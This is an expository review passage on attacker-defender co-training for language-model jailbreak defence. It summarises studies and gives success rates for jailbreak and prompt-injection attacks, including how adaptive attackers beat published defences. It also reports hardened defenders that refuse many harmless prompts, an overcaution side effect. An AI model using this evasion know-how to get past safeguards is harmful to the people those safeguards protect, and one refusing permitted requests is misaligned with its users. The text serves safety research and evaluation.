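In terms of the coupled NK model, the linear classifier has low K and high C. Its landscape has one peak for any given attack, and a single reversal by the attacker moves that peak to the other side of zero. Kauffman and Johnsen's rough dividing line places the classifier and attacker among the pairs that keep moving for a long time, which matches their behavior in training.

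However, the two systems differ in why they don't settle. Coupled NK agents with low K and high C keep moving because random changes in their payoffs rarely leave both on a peak at once. The classifier game cycles even though the attacker's reply is entirely predictable and an equilibrium exists at a known place. The xy game shows that the players' opposed goals cause the cycling. If both players instead wanted xy to be as low as possible, and had to keep their numbers between −1 and 1, the slopes would be as smooth as before and each player would affect the other just as strongly. But from almost any starting point, they would move to a corner where one number is 1 and the other −1, and stop.

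Overshooting has no direct counterpart in the NK model either, because its traits have only two states. If the classifier's weight could only be positive or negative, and the attacker's shift only +0.3 or −0.3, the game would be a version of matching pennies, with no pure equilibrium. The real game has an equilibrium because it also allows values between these extremes, including a weight of zero and a shift of −0.1. Smaller steps, friction and a longer memory help the players find such values.

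The two explanations therefore suggest different experiments. If an attacker and a defender keep moving because their landscapes have too few peaks, they should settle sooner on more rugged landscapes. If they keep moving because they oppose each other and overshoot, they should settle sooner when each adapts less completely to the other's latest version, even on the same landscapes.

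## What co-training experiments with language models show

Developers have good reason to want co-training to converge, because every reply is provably safe at a Nash equilibrium of Self-RedTeam, the game that Liu and colleagues analysed. If a run has reached such an equilibrium, the defender should respond safely even to prompts it did not see in training. A run can therefore be judged on its replies to new prompts as well as on whether the models have stopped changing.

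### What an equilibrium would guarantee

The proof is by contradiction. An unsafe reply earns the defender −1, and a safe one earns zero or more. Suppose the players are at equilibrium and the defender still gives an unsafe reply to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time, so its equilibrium strategy must also leave the defender with −1. But the defender could guarantee itself at least zero by refusing everything. It would gain by switching, so the players were not at equilibrium.

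The argument holds only if the attacker can send any prompt, the judge never rates a harmful reply as safe, and a safe reply is always available to the defender. The last condition may not hold. In training, Liu and colleagues penalise refusals of harmless prompts, because otherwise the defender could win by refusing everything. They treat such requirements as limits on the policies each player may use, and argue that the same guarantee still applies. But one of these limits, that the defender must not refuse harmless questions, rules out the refuse-everything defender on which the proof relies. The proof then needs another fallback, such as a defender that answers the attacker's harmless prompts and still replies safely to the harmful ones. A defender that must use the same parameters for all prompts may be unable to do this.

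*MAGIC* also points out that the guarantee holds only on average when the defender samples its replies at random. Suppose that, on some prompt, the defender gives an unsafe reply worth −1 one time in ten and a useful reply worth 0.5 the other nine times, for an average of 0.35. If the attacker can hold the defender's average to zero on other prompts, it never sends this one, so the defender has no incentive at equilibrium to fix its replies to it. *MAGIC* addresses this with a stricter concept, the subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must reply as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Any reply the defender might give is then safe, provided a safe fallback always exists.

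Neither proof addresses whether training reaches the equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. *MAGIC* trains the attacker and defender in turn to approximate alternating best responses, the procedure that cycles in matching pennies and in the linear classifier game.

### A defender that beats its own attacker

In Self-RedTeam, one language model plays both attacker and defender. Training starts from 26,000 plain requests, half harmful and half harmless. The attacker rewrites half of each kind, trying to make harmful requests look innocent and harmless ones look suspicious, and the rest go to the defender unchanged. A classifier called WildGuard classifies the defender's reply as harmful or not and as a refusal or not. The model reasons before it writes in each role, and this reasoning is hidden from the other role.

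As training went on, the defender's share of harmless replies levelled off near 100%. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that training had entered the region of safe defenders that the theorem describes. Their tests on other attacks can help check this interpretation, since no attack should succeed at an equilibrium over all prompts. These are the success rates of those attacks before and after training, in percent.

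| Model | Prewritten jailbreaks | Attacker that revises after each refusal | Attack spread over several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 86.6 → 53.9 | 29.7 → 14.8 | 88 → 62 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 86.4 → 48.9 | 30.5 → 18.5 | 88 → 80 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 74.2 → 37.2 | 21.8 → 10.8 | 76 → 66 |

The gains are large and extend to attacks the models never trained on. But a defender has not reached the equilibrium in the theorem if it stops almost all of its own attacker's attempts but fails on a third to a half of the prewritten jailbreaks. Its score against the current opponent has levelled off, which is the weakest of the four kinds of convergence.

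In the run that came closest to blocking every jailbreak, the model also moved towards the fallback of refusing everything. When Liu and colleagues trained a Llama model without the private reasoning, prewritten jailbreaks succeeded only 2.4% of the time, down from 67.5%, but the model answered just 53% of harmless prompts written to look harmful, down from 98%. With private reasoning and extra training on ordinary conversation, the model answered 94% of these harmless prompts, and 21% of the jailbreaks succeeded.

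Liu and colleagues also trained each role alone, and those runs settled faster. A defender trained on a fixed set of attacks soon gave almost no harmful replies to them. On the prewritten jailbreaks, however, its 14-billion-parameter version failed 50.5% of the time, while the co-trained one failed 37.2% of the time. An attacker trained against a fixed defender came to use one tactic in 86% of its attacks, while the co-trained attacker used no tactic in more than 30%. A learner converges more easily against a fixed opponent, but on a strategy specialised to that opponent.

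*MAGIC* trains the attacker and defender as separate models, on the grounds that the two roles pull shared parameters in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues, who used a single model, found that they had to scale each role's rewards separately for it to learn both. An ordinary chat model often refuses to write attacks, so *MAGIC* first trains its attacker on examples in 20 rewriting styles. *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites published results for *MAGIC* in which attack success fell from 36.5% to 2.3% on single adversarial prompts, but only from 94.9% to 85.4% when the attack ran over several turns.

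### Three rounds of falling harm scores

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest claim that a co-training run converged. The attacker is a 14-billion-parameter model that rewrites harmful requests and starts without any examples of jailbreaks. The attacker's reward is the product of two scores, one for getting a specific and convincing answer and one for how well that answer serves the original request. Because the scores are multiplied, the attacker gains nothing from a rewrite that gets an answer by dropping the harmful part.

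In each round, the attacker trains against a frozen defender, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the researchers collect the rewrites that worked. The defender then trains on those rewrites in two stages. First, reinforcement learning gets it to refuse some of them. Then supervised training on its best refusals, mixed with ordinary helpful answers, makes the refusals consistent.

Markasserithodi and colleagues then test the defender on five families of attack not used in its training. They score each answer's harm from 0 to 1, where a refusal scores 0 and more convincing and specific answers score higher.

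| Round | Defender's mean harm score on unseen attacks | Attacker's raw success rate | Convincingness of the answers it gets (out of 5) | Attacker's harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.479 | | | |
| 1 | 0.272 | 0.51 | 4.79 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.162 | 0.62 | 2.83 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.115 | 0.76 | 2.38 | 0.22 |

The defender's harm score fell by 0.207, then 0.110, then 0.047. Markasserithodi and colleagues call this shrinking "the characteristic signature of a converging adversarial game". But a score that cannot go below zero must eventually fall by smaller amounts, however the attacker and defender behave. The percentage reductions shrank much less, from 43% to 40% to 29%. Three rounds are also too few to show where the score would end up. It would level off near 0.08 if each further drop were 43% of the one before, as the third was of the second, but would approach zero if it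 kept falling by 29% a round.

The attacker's raw success rate rose more in round 3 than in round 2, which, taken alone, would suggest that the attacker was winning. But its harm score had almost stopped falling, which would suggest that the contest had nearly settled. The attacks were succeeding more often but producing less harmful responses.

The attacker's harm score also gives a rough lower bound on how much harm an optimised attacker can get out of a defender, since each attacker trains against a frozen defender. Going by the order of training, the score was 0.47 against the untrained defender, 0.24 against the round-1 defender and 0.22 against the round-2 defender. The second round of hardening cut harm from the unseen attacks by 40%, but cut harm from a freshly trained attacker by less than 10%. This is some evidence of a plateau, though at a level where the attacker still succeeds.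 No attacker trained against the round-3 defender, so there is no score for it.

The three rounds do support cumulative improvement. The five unseen families are a fixed set of methods, so a defender repeating a short cycle would probably have done worse on some of them by round 3. This happened in only one result, where learning to resist one kind of disguise weakened the defender's resistance to another. On one of the two sets of requests, attacks translated into little-used languages scored 0.040 before training, 0.115 after round 1 and 0.104 after round 3. The harm is slight in absolute terms, but the defender's refusal rate on these prompts fell from 92% before training to 79% at the end.

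### Training on one family of attack

Markasserithodi and colleagues also repeated the first round using attacks from a single family, PAIR, in place of the attacker's rewrites, and kept everything else the same. In PAIR, a model revises its prompt after each refusal. The table gives harm scores averaged over the two sets of requests.

| Attack family | Untrained | Trained on PAIR only | Round 1 | Round 3 |
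|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (revision after refusals) | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| TAP (tree search over rewrites) | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| AutoDAN (mutation and selection) | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| PAP (persuasion) | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The defender that trained only on PAIR became very good at resisting PAIR, but its resistance to other attacks barely changed. In this it resembles the defender with one filter. An attacker facing it would do best to switch to another family of attacks, and if the defender retrained on only the newest family each time, the two could cycle. Training on the co-trained attacker's rewrites gave broader protection, but even after three rounds it protected less well against PAIR than training directly on PAIR did.

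The broader protection made the defender less useful. After round 1, it refused none of 100 everyday requests, but its score on a general conversation test fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10, with the largest losses in mathematics, science and the humanities. It also answered only 44% of 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones. Liu and colleagues measured 92% for the same base model before any hardening. Among these prompts, the defender answered 96% of questions about public figures' privacy but only 8% of those set in games or stories, because its attacker had relied heavily on fiction. Markasserithodi and colleagues report these side effects for round 1 only. Refusals of attacks kept rising in rounds 2 and 3, so part of the later fall in harm may have come from the defender becoming even less willing to answer anything.

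### An arms race with level scores

Pahwa and colleagues ran a much longer contest and tested its players against frozen opponents. Their main setting is code security. The attacker edits a real application so that the edit does its stated job but hides a known type of weakness. The defender reviews the edit and judges whether it is safe. The researchers decide who is right by running the code, so there is no judge model to fool. An attack counts only if the application still builds and passes its tests and a working exploit succeeds against it.

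Each side is a population of four adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to one frozen language model. The researchers freeze one population while they update the other. Every 50 rounds, they remove the adapter with the lowest combined score for performance and distinctiveness and replace it with a variation on the better ones. A run lasts 1,000 rounds.

Over a run, the attackers' success at getting weaknesses past the original defender rose from 19% to 37%, and the defenders' accuracy against the original attacker rose from 62% to 89%. The attackers' success against defenders from the same point in the run stayed around 14%, with a total drift of half a percentage point, so that measure alone would not have shown that both sides were improving.

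Pahwa and colleagues saved versions of the attacker and the defender during the run and tested them against each other. The figures are the share of working attacks that got past the defender.

| | Earlier attackers | Attackers of the same date | Later attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders | 5% | 14% | 38% |

Attackers do worse against defenders from later in training than against defenders from earlier. Each side improves by roughly 30 percentage points over the run, and these gains roughly cancel when the opponents have trained for the same time. Biologists interpret this pattern in time-shift experiments as an arms race. If the two sides were cycling instead, the first column would rise for attackers from far enough back.

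Some attackers do better against particular defenders than their general strength predicts, and this variation is six times what sampling noise would produce. Pahwa and colleagues interpreted this as a hint of specialisation on top of general skill, but did not test its significance because rates close to zero can produce the same pattern. They also decided against a common test for cycles, which counts pairs of versions where neither is better against every opponent. With this much noise, about 14 of the 15 possible pairs would qualify by chance.

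One of their measurements comes close to coupling in Kauffman and Johnsen's sense. They measured how much a player's latest strategy helps predict the opponent's next one, beyond what the opponent's own previous strategy predicts. The result was 0.24 units of information, compared with 0.03 when they shifted the two records out of step. The effect disappeared when they froze the attacker. The players therefore responded to each other, although this measures how strongly their moves are linked, not how many traits are involved.

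A smaller experiment in the same paper shows why a short record is weak evidence of a cycle. The models' weights stayed frozen for 36 rounds, and both sides adapted only by keeping written notes on what had worked. Over three successive blocks of twelve rounds, the attacker's success rate rose from 33% to 71% and then fell to 29%, as it might in a cycle. But each block contained only six or seven real attacks, and in simulations, an attacker that never adapted produced swings at least that large in 28% of runs.

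### Collapse onto one strategy

Pahwa and colleagues use populations because, in their account, a single attacker and defender collapse onto one strategy and then stop learning. This can be hard to see from the defender's training reward, which keeps rising against an attacker that has stopped improving.

A run counts as collapsed if, for example, the defender approves or rejects nearly everything, or the attacker's methods become almost identical. With the full method, one run in 12 collapsed. When weak adapters were no longer replaced and distinctiveness was no longer rewarded, five in 12 collapsed, even though each side still had four adapters. The adapters had become more alike, and the variety of methods in use fell from 5.4 to 3.2 on a six-point scale. Having several learners is therefore not enough to keep them different. In the jailbreak version, a single pair used 3.1 of six families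 of tactics, while the populations used 5.4.

The effect on the defender shows up on applications it had never seen, where guessing would score 50%.

| How the defender trained | Accuracy on unseen applications |
|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 59.3% |
| Against a frozen attacker | 60.8% |
| In a single co-trained pair | 61.4% |
| In four separate pairs whose defenders vote | 62.2% |
| In co-trained populations | 64.8% |

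Pahwa and colleagues conclude that the gain depends on an opponent that adapts. It also seems to depend on variety, because the single pair in the table did barely better than a defender facing a frozen attacker.

A collapsed run need not be at an equilibrium of any kind, though it may look as if it has converged because its scores are flat and its parameters hardly move. In most of these studies, reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same task and shifts the model towards the better ones, so the model learns nothing if all the attempts score the same. In Pahwa and colleagues' jailbreak setting, an attacker without preliminary training produced a working jailbreak only 4% of the time. Each update compared two attackers, and at that rate both would fail in about 92% of comparisons, so training stalled even though better attacks existed.

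Markasserithodi and colleagues had the same problem with their defender. Before training, it refused nearly all of the plain harmful requests and complied with nearly all of the attacker's rewrites, so its attempts at any one prompt seldom differed. Reinforcement learning raised its refusal rate on the rewrites from zero to 48%, and raising it further required the supervised stage.

In the coupled NK model, an agent stops changing only when no single change would help. A language model learns only from the outputs it tries, so when its parameters stop changing, it may have reached a peak, or it may have stopped producing the varied outputs that would reveal an improvement.

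### Jailbreak guards and past opponents

Pahwa and colleagues applied the same method to jailbreaks. The attackers rewrite harmful requests, and the defenders are guard models that decide whether to block a prompt before it reaches a separate, frozen chat model. Running code cannot determine whether the chat model's answer was harmful, so a classifier does this during training. Other classifiers do the final scoring, so the guard cannot score well merely by fitting the classifier used in training.

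On a public test set of 1,725 prompts, attack success fell from 36.0% with no guard to 4.6% with the new guard. About half of those prompts are harmless, which lowers both figures. Among the harmful ones, the rate fell from 72.0% to 9.2%. Attack success on the full set was 8.2% with a guard from a single co-trained pair and 8.9% with WildGuard, an existing guard of the same size. The system refused 3.8% of 250 safe prompts with the new guard in place, compared with 2.1% for the chat model alone, so the improvement did not come from blocking everything.

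That test uses prewritten prompts. To find out whether the two sides had improved against each other, Pahwa and colleagues also ran their final attackers against guards from different stages of training.

| Guard facing the final attackers | Attack success |
|---|---|
| A quarter of the way through training | 38.2% |
| Halfway through | 31.5% |
| Trained against a frozen attacker | 18.6% |
| Final co-trained guard | 9.3% |

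Attackers from a quarter of the way through training succeeded against the final guard 5.1% of the time, and those from halfway through succeeded 6.4% of the time. Older attackers did worse, so the guard had not forgotten how to stop them. This is the most direct test for forgetting in these experiments, and the result matches the one in code security. The attackers' success rate against the current guard again stayed level at about 11%, while their success rate against the original guard rose from 14% to 41%.

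The attackers also learned more than the quirks of their own opponent. Their success rate against WildGuard, which took no part in the training, rose from 12.4% to 27.8%. The public test prompts got past WildGuard only 8.9% of the time, which shows how much a guard's score depends on the attacker. Tests with the final attackers don't show whether the co-trained guard would withstand an attacker built after its training ended, because those attackers had trained alongside it.

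### Settling or a slow cycle

The studies measured different things, and most of their evidence bears on scores, not on whether the players had stopped moving.

| Study | Length | Against the current opponent | Against fixed or past opponents | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 200 steps | Harmless replies near 100% | Fewer successes for unseen attacks, but many remain | Scores levelled off short of the safe equilibrium |
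| *MAGIC* | Alternating phases | | 2.3% on single prompts, 85.4% over several turns | Strong defence against one form of attack |
| Markasserithodi and colleagues | 3 rounds | Raw success rises, harm score flattens | Harm from unseen attacks falls each round | Cumulative gains, too few rounds to show a limit |
| Pahwa and colleagues, code | 1,000 rounds | Level at 14% | Both sides improve, and old attacks stay weak | Arms race |
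| Pahwa and colleagues, jailbreaks | 1,000 rounds | Level at about 11% | Both sides improve, and old attacks stay weak | Arms race |

Three rounds can reveal only the shortest cycles. Matching pennies repeats after two rounds, but an attacker that rotates through ten disguises does not return to the first until round 11. Markasserithodi and colleagues also did not test their third defender against their first attacker, which would have checked directly for a short cycle.

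The 200 steps in Self-RedTeam are also hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues reduced the step size on a schedule, to about a third of its original value by the end of the run. The smaller steps would have slowed any motion, whether towards an equilibrium or around one. As in the other studies, a penalty also kept the model near its starting point, so even a run that came to rest might have reached an equilibrium of the penalised game only.

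Only the runs by Pahwa and colleagues are long enough to provide much evidence about cycles. Their jailbreak attackers use six broad families of tactics and could have rotated through all six many times in 1,000 rounds, but tests against past opponents show no such rotation. One reason may be that a population already using five of the six families at once has only one left to rotate to. Tactics within a family can vary endlessly, though, and a cycle longer than 1,000 rounds would look exactly like an arms race throughout the run.

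These runs do not show settling either. Against the final attackers, the guard improved by about 7 percentage points between the first quarter and the midpoint of training and by 22 points in the second half. Part of the later gain must reflect practice against those same attackers, but one would not expect such a gain from a guard that was settling. Even flat curves would not have proved settling, because Liu and colleagues and Pahwa and colleagues both plot averages over three runs, and runs that oscillate out of step can average to a nearly flat line.

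To tell the possibilities apart, researchers would need a run several times as long, and they would need to test the newest version of each side against all its earlier opponents at regular intervals. If the attacker and defender were converging, new versions would stop improving on old ones. If they were in a slow cycle, attacks that had long stopped working would start to succeed again.

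## Equilibria that hold only against the moves that were searched

A pair that has stopped changing may start again if one side learns to make bigger moves. Kauffman and Johnsen tested this with pairs of agents that had 24 traits each. In most of their simulations, an agent tried changing one trait per turn. In this test, it tried changing 2, 4, 8, 16 or all 24 at once and kept the result if it was fitter.

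In their three-trait example, 111 is a peak for an agent that changes one trait at a time, but an agent that can change two at once can move from there to the higher peak at 100. A pair stops changing only when both agents are on a peak, so the number of local equilibria falls very quickly as the search range widens. These are the expected numbers for agents with 24 traits and independent, fully random payoffs.

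| Traits an agent can change at once | Alternatives within range | Expected local equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 450 billion |
| up to 2 | 300 | 3.1 billion |
| up to 4 | 12,950 | 1.7 million |
| up to 8 | 1.3 million | 174 |
| up to 24 | 16.8 million | 1 |

In the last row, each agent can switch to any configuration, so the one remaining equilibrium is a true Nash equilibrium. With exactly opposed payoffs, the expected number of equilibria starts at only 0.18 and falls below 10^(−24) once the attacker alone can change two traits at once.

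Kauffman and Johnsen likewise report that pairs became less likely to settle as the range widened. But at C = 1, fitness peaked when agents changed two or four traits at once, whatever the value of K, and fell when they changed more. The fall was steepest on smooth landscapes, where a large step risks all the gains that a small step would mostly preserve. Stronger coupling usually made the best range smaller.

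A wide range is also hard to search thoroughly. These runs lasted 250 generations with one try per turn, enough to cover only about 2% of the alternatives within four changes. An agent with a wide range may therefore stop changing because it is on a peak or because it hasn't yet found an improvement.

### Defences that looked finished

Developers often test a jailbreak defence on a fixed collection of known attacks. An attack success rate near zero shows that the defence holds against that collection, much as 111 holds against single changes. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attackers adapted to each one. The papers that introduced these defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. The new attackers included programs that learned from the defended model's responses and more than 500 people who joined a competition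 with $20,000 in prizes.

The adapted attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. Only two of the defences are mainly against jailbreaks. One adds an optimised safety prompt, and the attackers beat it 98% of the time. The other trains the model on existing attacks, and the adapted attackers beat it every time. The remaining ten guard against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. The search problem is similar because the attacker again needs a text that makes the model do something its developers tried to prevent.

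The table shows some of the prompt-injection results for two models. Each cell gives the success rate of a fixed attack, followed by that of an automated search with up to 800 queries.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% |
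| MELON (compares two runs of the model) | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never works, even without a defence, so it cannot show whether any of the defences help. Knowing about the defence also helped the attacker. Against MELON on a third model, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% of the time with a full description.

Stopping the search early can also make a defence look secure. Data Sentinel, a detector trained in a min-max game against adaptive attacks, is the closest of the 12 to a co-trained defender. At first, the learning attacker scored uniformly badly against it. Midway through training, the attacker found a few partial successes, quickly refined them, and eventually bypassed the detector in every case. Nasr and colleagues note that in image classification, only training that optimises attacks inside the loop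 has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in the loop. This supports co-training, but it also suggests that the resulting robustness may not extend to other kinds of attack.

Some defences hold up better. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer a disguised request as it would answer the plain one. During training, the model writes its own replies to the disguised request, and a frozen copy that sees only the plain request scores them. The older method trains the model to imitate replies written in advance. Han and colleagues then train a separate attacker against each defended model. The table gives attack success rates in percent, first for fixed attacks and then for the attacker trained against each model.

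| Model | No added training | Replies written in advance | Model's own replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 32 → 95 | 0 → 17 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 38 → 100 | 4 → 12 | 0 → 1 |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 36 → 94 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 |

On the smallest model, both methods look perfect against fixed attacks, and only the adapted attacker reveals a difference. But that attacker's search was limited. It was a 7-billion-parameter model that practised on 15 harmful requests, and its starting examples came from the same family of attacks that the defenders had trained on. In the test, it had eight sessions per request, with up to five attempts each. Zero successes on 83 requests is also compatible with a true success rate of up to 4.4%.

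Some of the robustness came with a large loss of ability. After training on replies written in advance, gpt-oss solved only 7% of a set of mathematics problems, down from 91%, and a model that weak is of little use to an attacker. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on its own replies fell from 81% to 59% on the same problems.

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) reports that adaptive tests can change which of two defences looks better. Under adaptive attack, adding a second defence on the prompt side helped little, while checking the reply helped more, provided the model could detect its own harmful output. The attacks took about four minutes per harmful request on one consumer graphics card, so small developers can run such tests.

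*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) also finds large differences between safeguards. In one attack condition, attacks succeeded against an undefended model about 74% of the time. Five of the six safeguards that did not use a guard model left that rate within its margin of error, while a guard model cut it to 3%. The grader refused to score 240 of the study's 8,003 replies. A second grader classified 167 of those as successful attacks, so leaving out the unscored replies would have made the safeguards look better than they were.

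### Deployed models

In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested flagship models from four companies. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*) split known jailbreaks into 67 components, which combine in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced tester had chosen. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biology or hacking.

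| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the tester | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The zeros are impressive but apply only to this search. Timm and colleagues left out all attacks that adjust to the target's responses, the kind the automated attackers used to beat most of the 12 published defences. Even among the combinations they sampled from, finding none in 1,000 random tries is compatible, at 95% confidence, with about 0.3% of them working, or 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The tester's 500 failures make a number that large less likely but don't rule it out.

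Repeated hardening seems to have helped. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic introduced with a model in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. The same tests also found no universal jailbreaks for the companies' previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Progress at other companies was less even. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks the tester found in biology fell from ten to zero, but the numbers in the other four areas stayed similar or rose. Developers also patch jailbreaks that circulate publicly, but such a patch blocks one attack and leaves close variants open. Timm and colleagues therefore rebuilt published attacks instead of copying them, reasoning that the underlying idea still works after a developer has blocked the exact wording.

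Government testers have seen similar gains. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, says the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours for some models. Yet the institute had jailbroken every system it tested. Protection also varied by subject, with jailbreaks taking five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

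These comparisons are between successive releases, which may differ in more than their safety training. They show that attacks became harder to find, but not whether any that had stopped working later worked again.

### Many attackers, one defender

A public model faces many attackers at once. Kauffman and Johnsen's rough boundary for settling, K = S × C, uses the total number of agents, S. Jailbreakers mostly affect the defender rather than one another, so each agent's number of neighbours is a better guide than S. With 100 attackers, the defender has 100 neighbours and each attacker has one. If C = 2, the defender's boundary would be somewhere near K = 200 and each attacker's near K = 2. A defender with fewer than 200 traits could not reach its boundary.

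This probably overstates the problem because it assumes that the attackers have nothing in common. Kauffman and Johnsen call that assumption a worst case and remark that rabbits and hares probably look much the same to a fox. Jailbreakers share methods on forums and in code repositories, and the tester in the FAR.AI study relied on a small set of effective components. Thousands of attackers may therefore put no more pressure on the defender than a few with distinct methods would.

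But even similar attackers can search more widely together than any one of them could alone. In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, at most 2.4% of submissions against each of the six models protected by MELON succeeded. They also compared people with the automated search on 29 combinations of model, defence and task. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the best participant who tried all 29 succeeded on 75% and the automated search on 69%, though it had only one run at each.

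If 500 attackers each have an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.3%. Real attackers are not independent, but one who finds a universal jailbreak can share it with the rest. The defender's safety therefore depends more on the best attacker than on the average one.

Raj and Deb propose preparing for this by evolving populations of attackers and defenders. They adapt a method for optimising strategies in simulated wargames and have not yet tested it on language models. Every attacker plays every defender, and a strategy's fitness combines its results against all opponents, so it can't do well just by exploiting one of them. The two populations take turns evolving. Each keeps several strategies that balance its goals differently, such as a strict guardrail that blocks more ordinary users and a lenient one that lets more attacks through.

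They also suggest measuring how much the contest lowers each side's performance. For an attacker, this would be the gap between its success against an undefended model and its success after the two populations have evolved together. A large gap would mean that the guardrails greatly reduce the attackers' success.

Average fitness can overstate how safe a defender is. A defender that stops 99 out of 100 attackers scores 99%, but real attackers would switch to the attack that works. Testing each of a thousand attackers against each of a hundred defenders would take 100,000 matches per generation, each with at least one call to a language model. Raj and Deb expect researchers will have to estimate some results or sample opponents, which would narrow the search again. It is also unknown whether taking turns still keeps the two sides in step when thousands of attackers update on different schedules.

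### When attacks cost too much

A defender may not need to withstand every possible attack. If finding a better attack costs more than the attack is worth, a cost-conscious attacker will stop looking, even though a better attack exists. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) argues that developers should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers instead of aiming for perfect robustness. Computer security has long used a similar standard, the work factor, which is the effort needed to break into a system.

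Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the computation an attack needs to succeed on half of 200 harmful requests, with at most ten queries per request. They report it in trillions of arithmetic operations per request.

| Model | Search guided by the model's gradients | Revision by another model | Ready-made templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 400 | 39 | 23 |
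| Qwen3, 4 billion | half not reached | 31 | 21 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, with extra safety training | 189 | 45 | 25 |

An attacker can choose the method that takes the least effort, so the lowest figure in each row matters most. The gradient-guided search takes 20 times as much effort against the larger Qwen2.5 model as against the smaller one, but the easiest attack takes only about three times as much. Extra safety training on Qwen3 somewhat increased the effort needed for the two easier attacks, but it also raised the gradient-guided search's success rate after ten queries from 36% to 67%.

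Later training can also undo earlier gains. In another model family, Tulu 3, the attack that needed the least compute took 52 trillion operations after the first stage of training on instructions and 26 trillion after two more stages. A developer that keeps updating a deployed model would therefore need to keep measuring how much compute attacks take.

Nasr and colleagues set a higher standard. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a day's work on a cluster of ordinary processors can break it, whereas breaking good encryption takes more computation than anyone has. The defences they tested fall far short of either standard. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries, counting only successful searches, was 13 without a defence and between 14 and 46 with one.

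The price of finding an attack can also deter attackers less than it appears to. Someone who spends $278 on a universal jailbreak can reuse and share it, so the cost per harmful answer may be tiny. Attackers can also choose the least protected model that is capable enough for their purpose, and a universal jailbreak cost as little as $58 among the four models in the FAR.AI test. That price assumes access to FAR.AI's tools, and attackers without them might pay more. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a rating system whose criteria include what a jailbreak lets people do, how widely it works and how easy it is to deploy.

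The effort needed to jailbreak a system can fall suddenly when attackers find a better method. The seven hours that Davies reports is how long human experts took. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

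## Where the random-landscape assumptions fail for language models

In the coupled NK model, whether coevolution settles depends on ruggedness, K, and coupling, C. Both are numbers of traits, so applying the model to jailbreaking first requires deciding what counts as a trait in a language model, and there is more than one candidate.

| | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Traits (N) | Tokens in the prompt, or attack strategies that are present or absent | Weights, or refusal behaviours that are present or absent |
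| Ruggedness (K) | How many other strategies affect whether a given one works | How many other behaviours affect whether a given one helps |
| Coupling (C) | How many defender behaviours affect whether a strategy works | How many attack strategies affect whether a behaviour helps |

In the most detailed description, the attacker's traits are tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads) and the defender's traits are its weights. This description is complete, but a long prompt has thousands of tokens, a defender has billions of weights, and a single weight means little by itself. A coarser description treats each attack strategy as a trait, such as each of the 67 jailbreak components that FAR.AI combined. The defender's traits are then behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests disguised as fiction.

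Some defenders do consist of such parts. In *FORK*, Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) train a guardrail for AI agents that act on a user's behalf, for example by making payments. Training edits a library of written rules, each stating when it applies and what to do, and leaves the guardrail's underlying model unchanged. The attacker has its own library.

In practice, the coupling C appears as a change in which edits the attacker should try next. If the attacker's most promising edits are still as promising after a defender's update, coupling is weak, even if the attacker's success rate has dropped.

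### Estimating ruggedness

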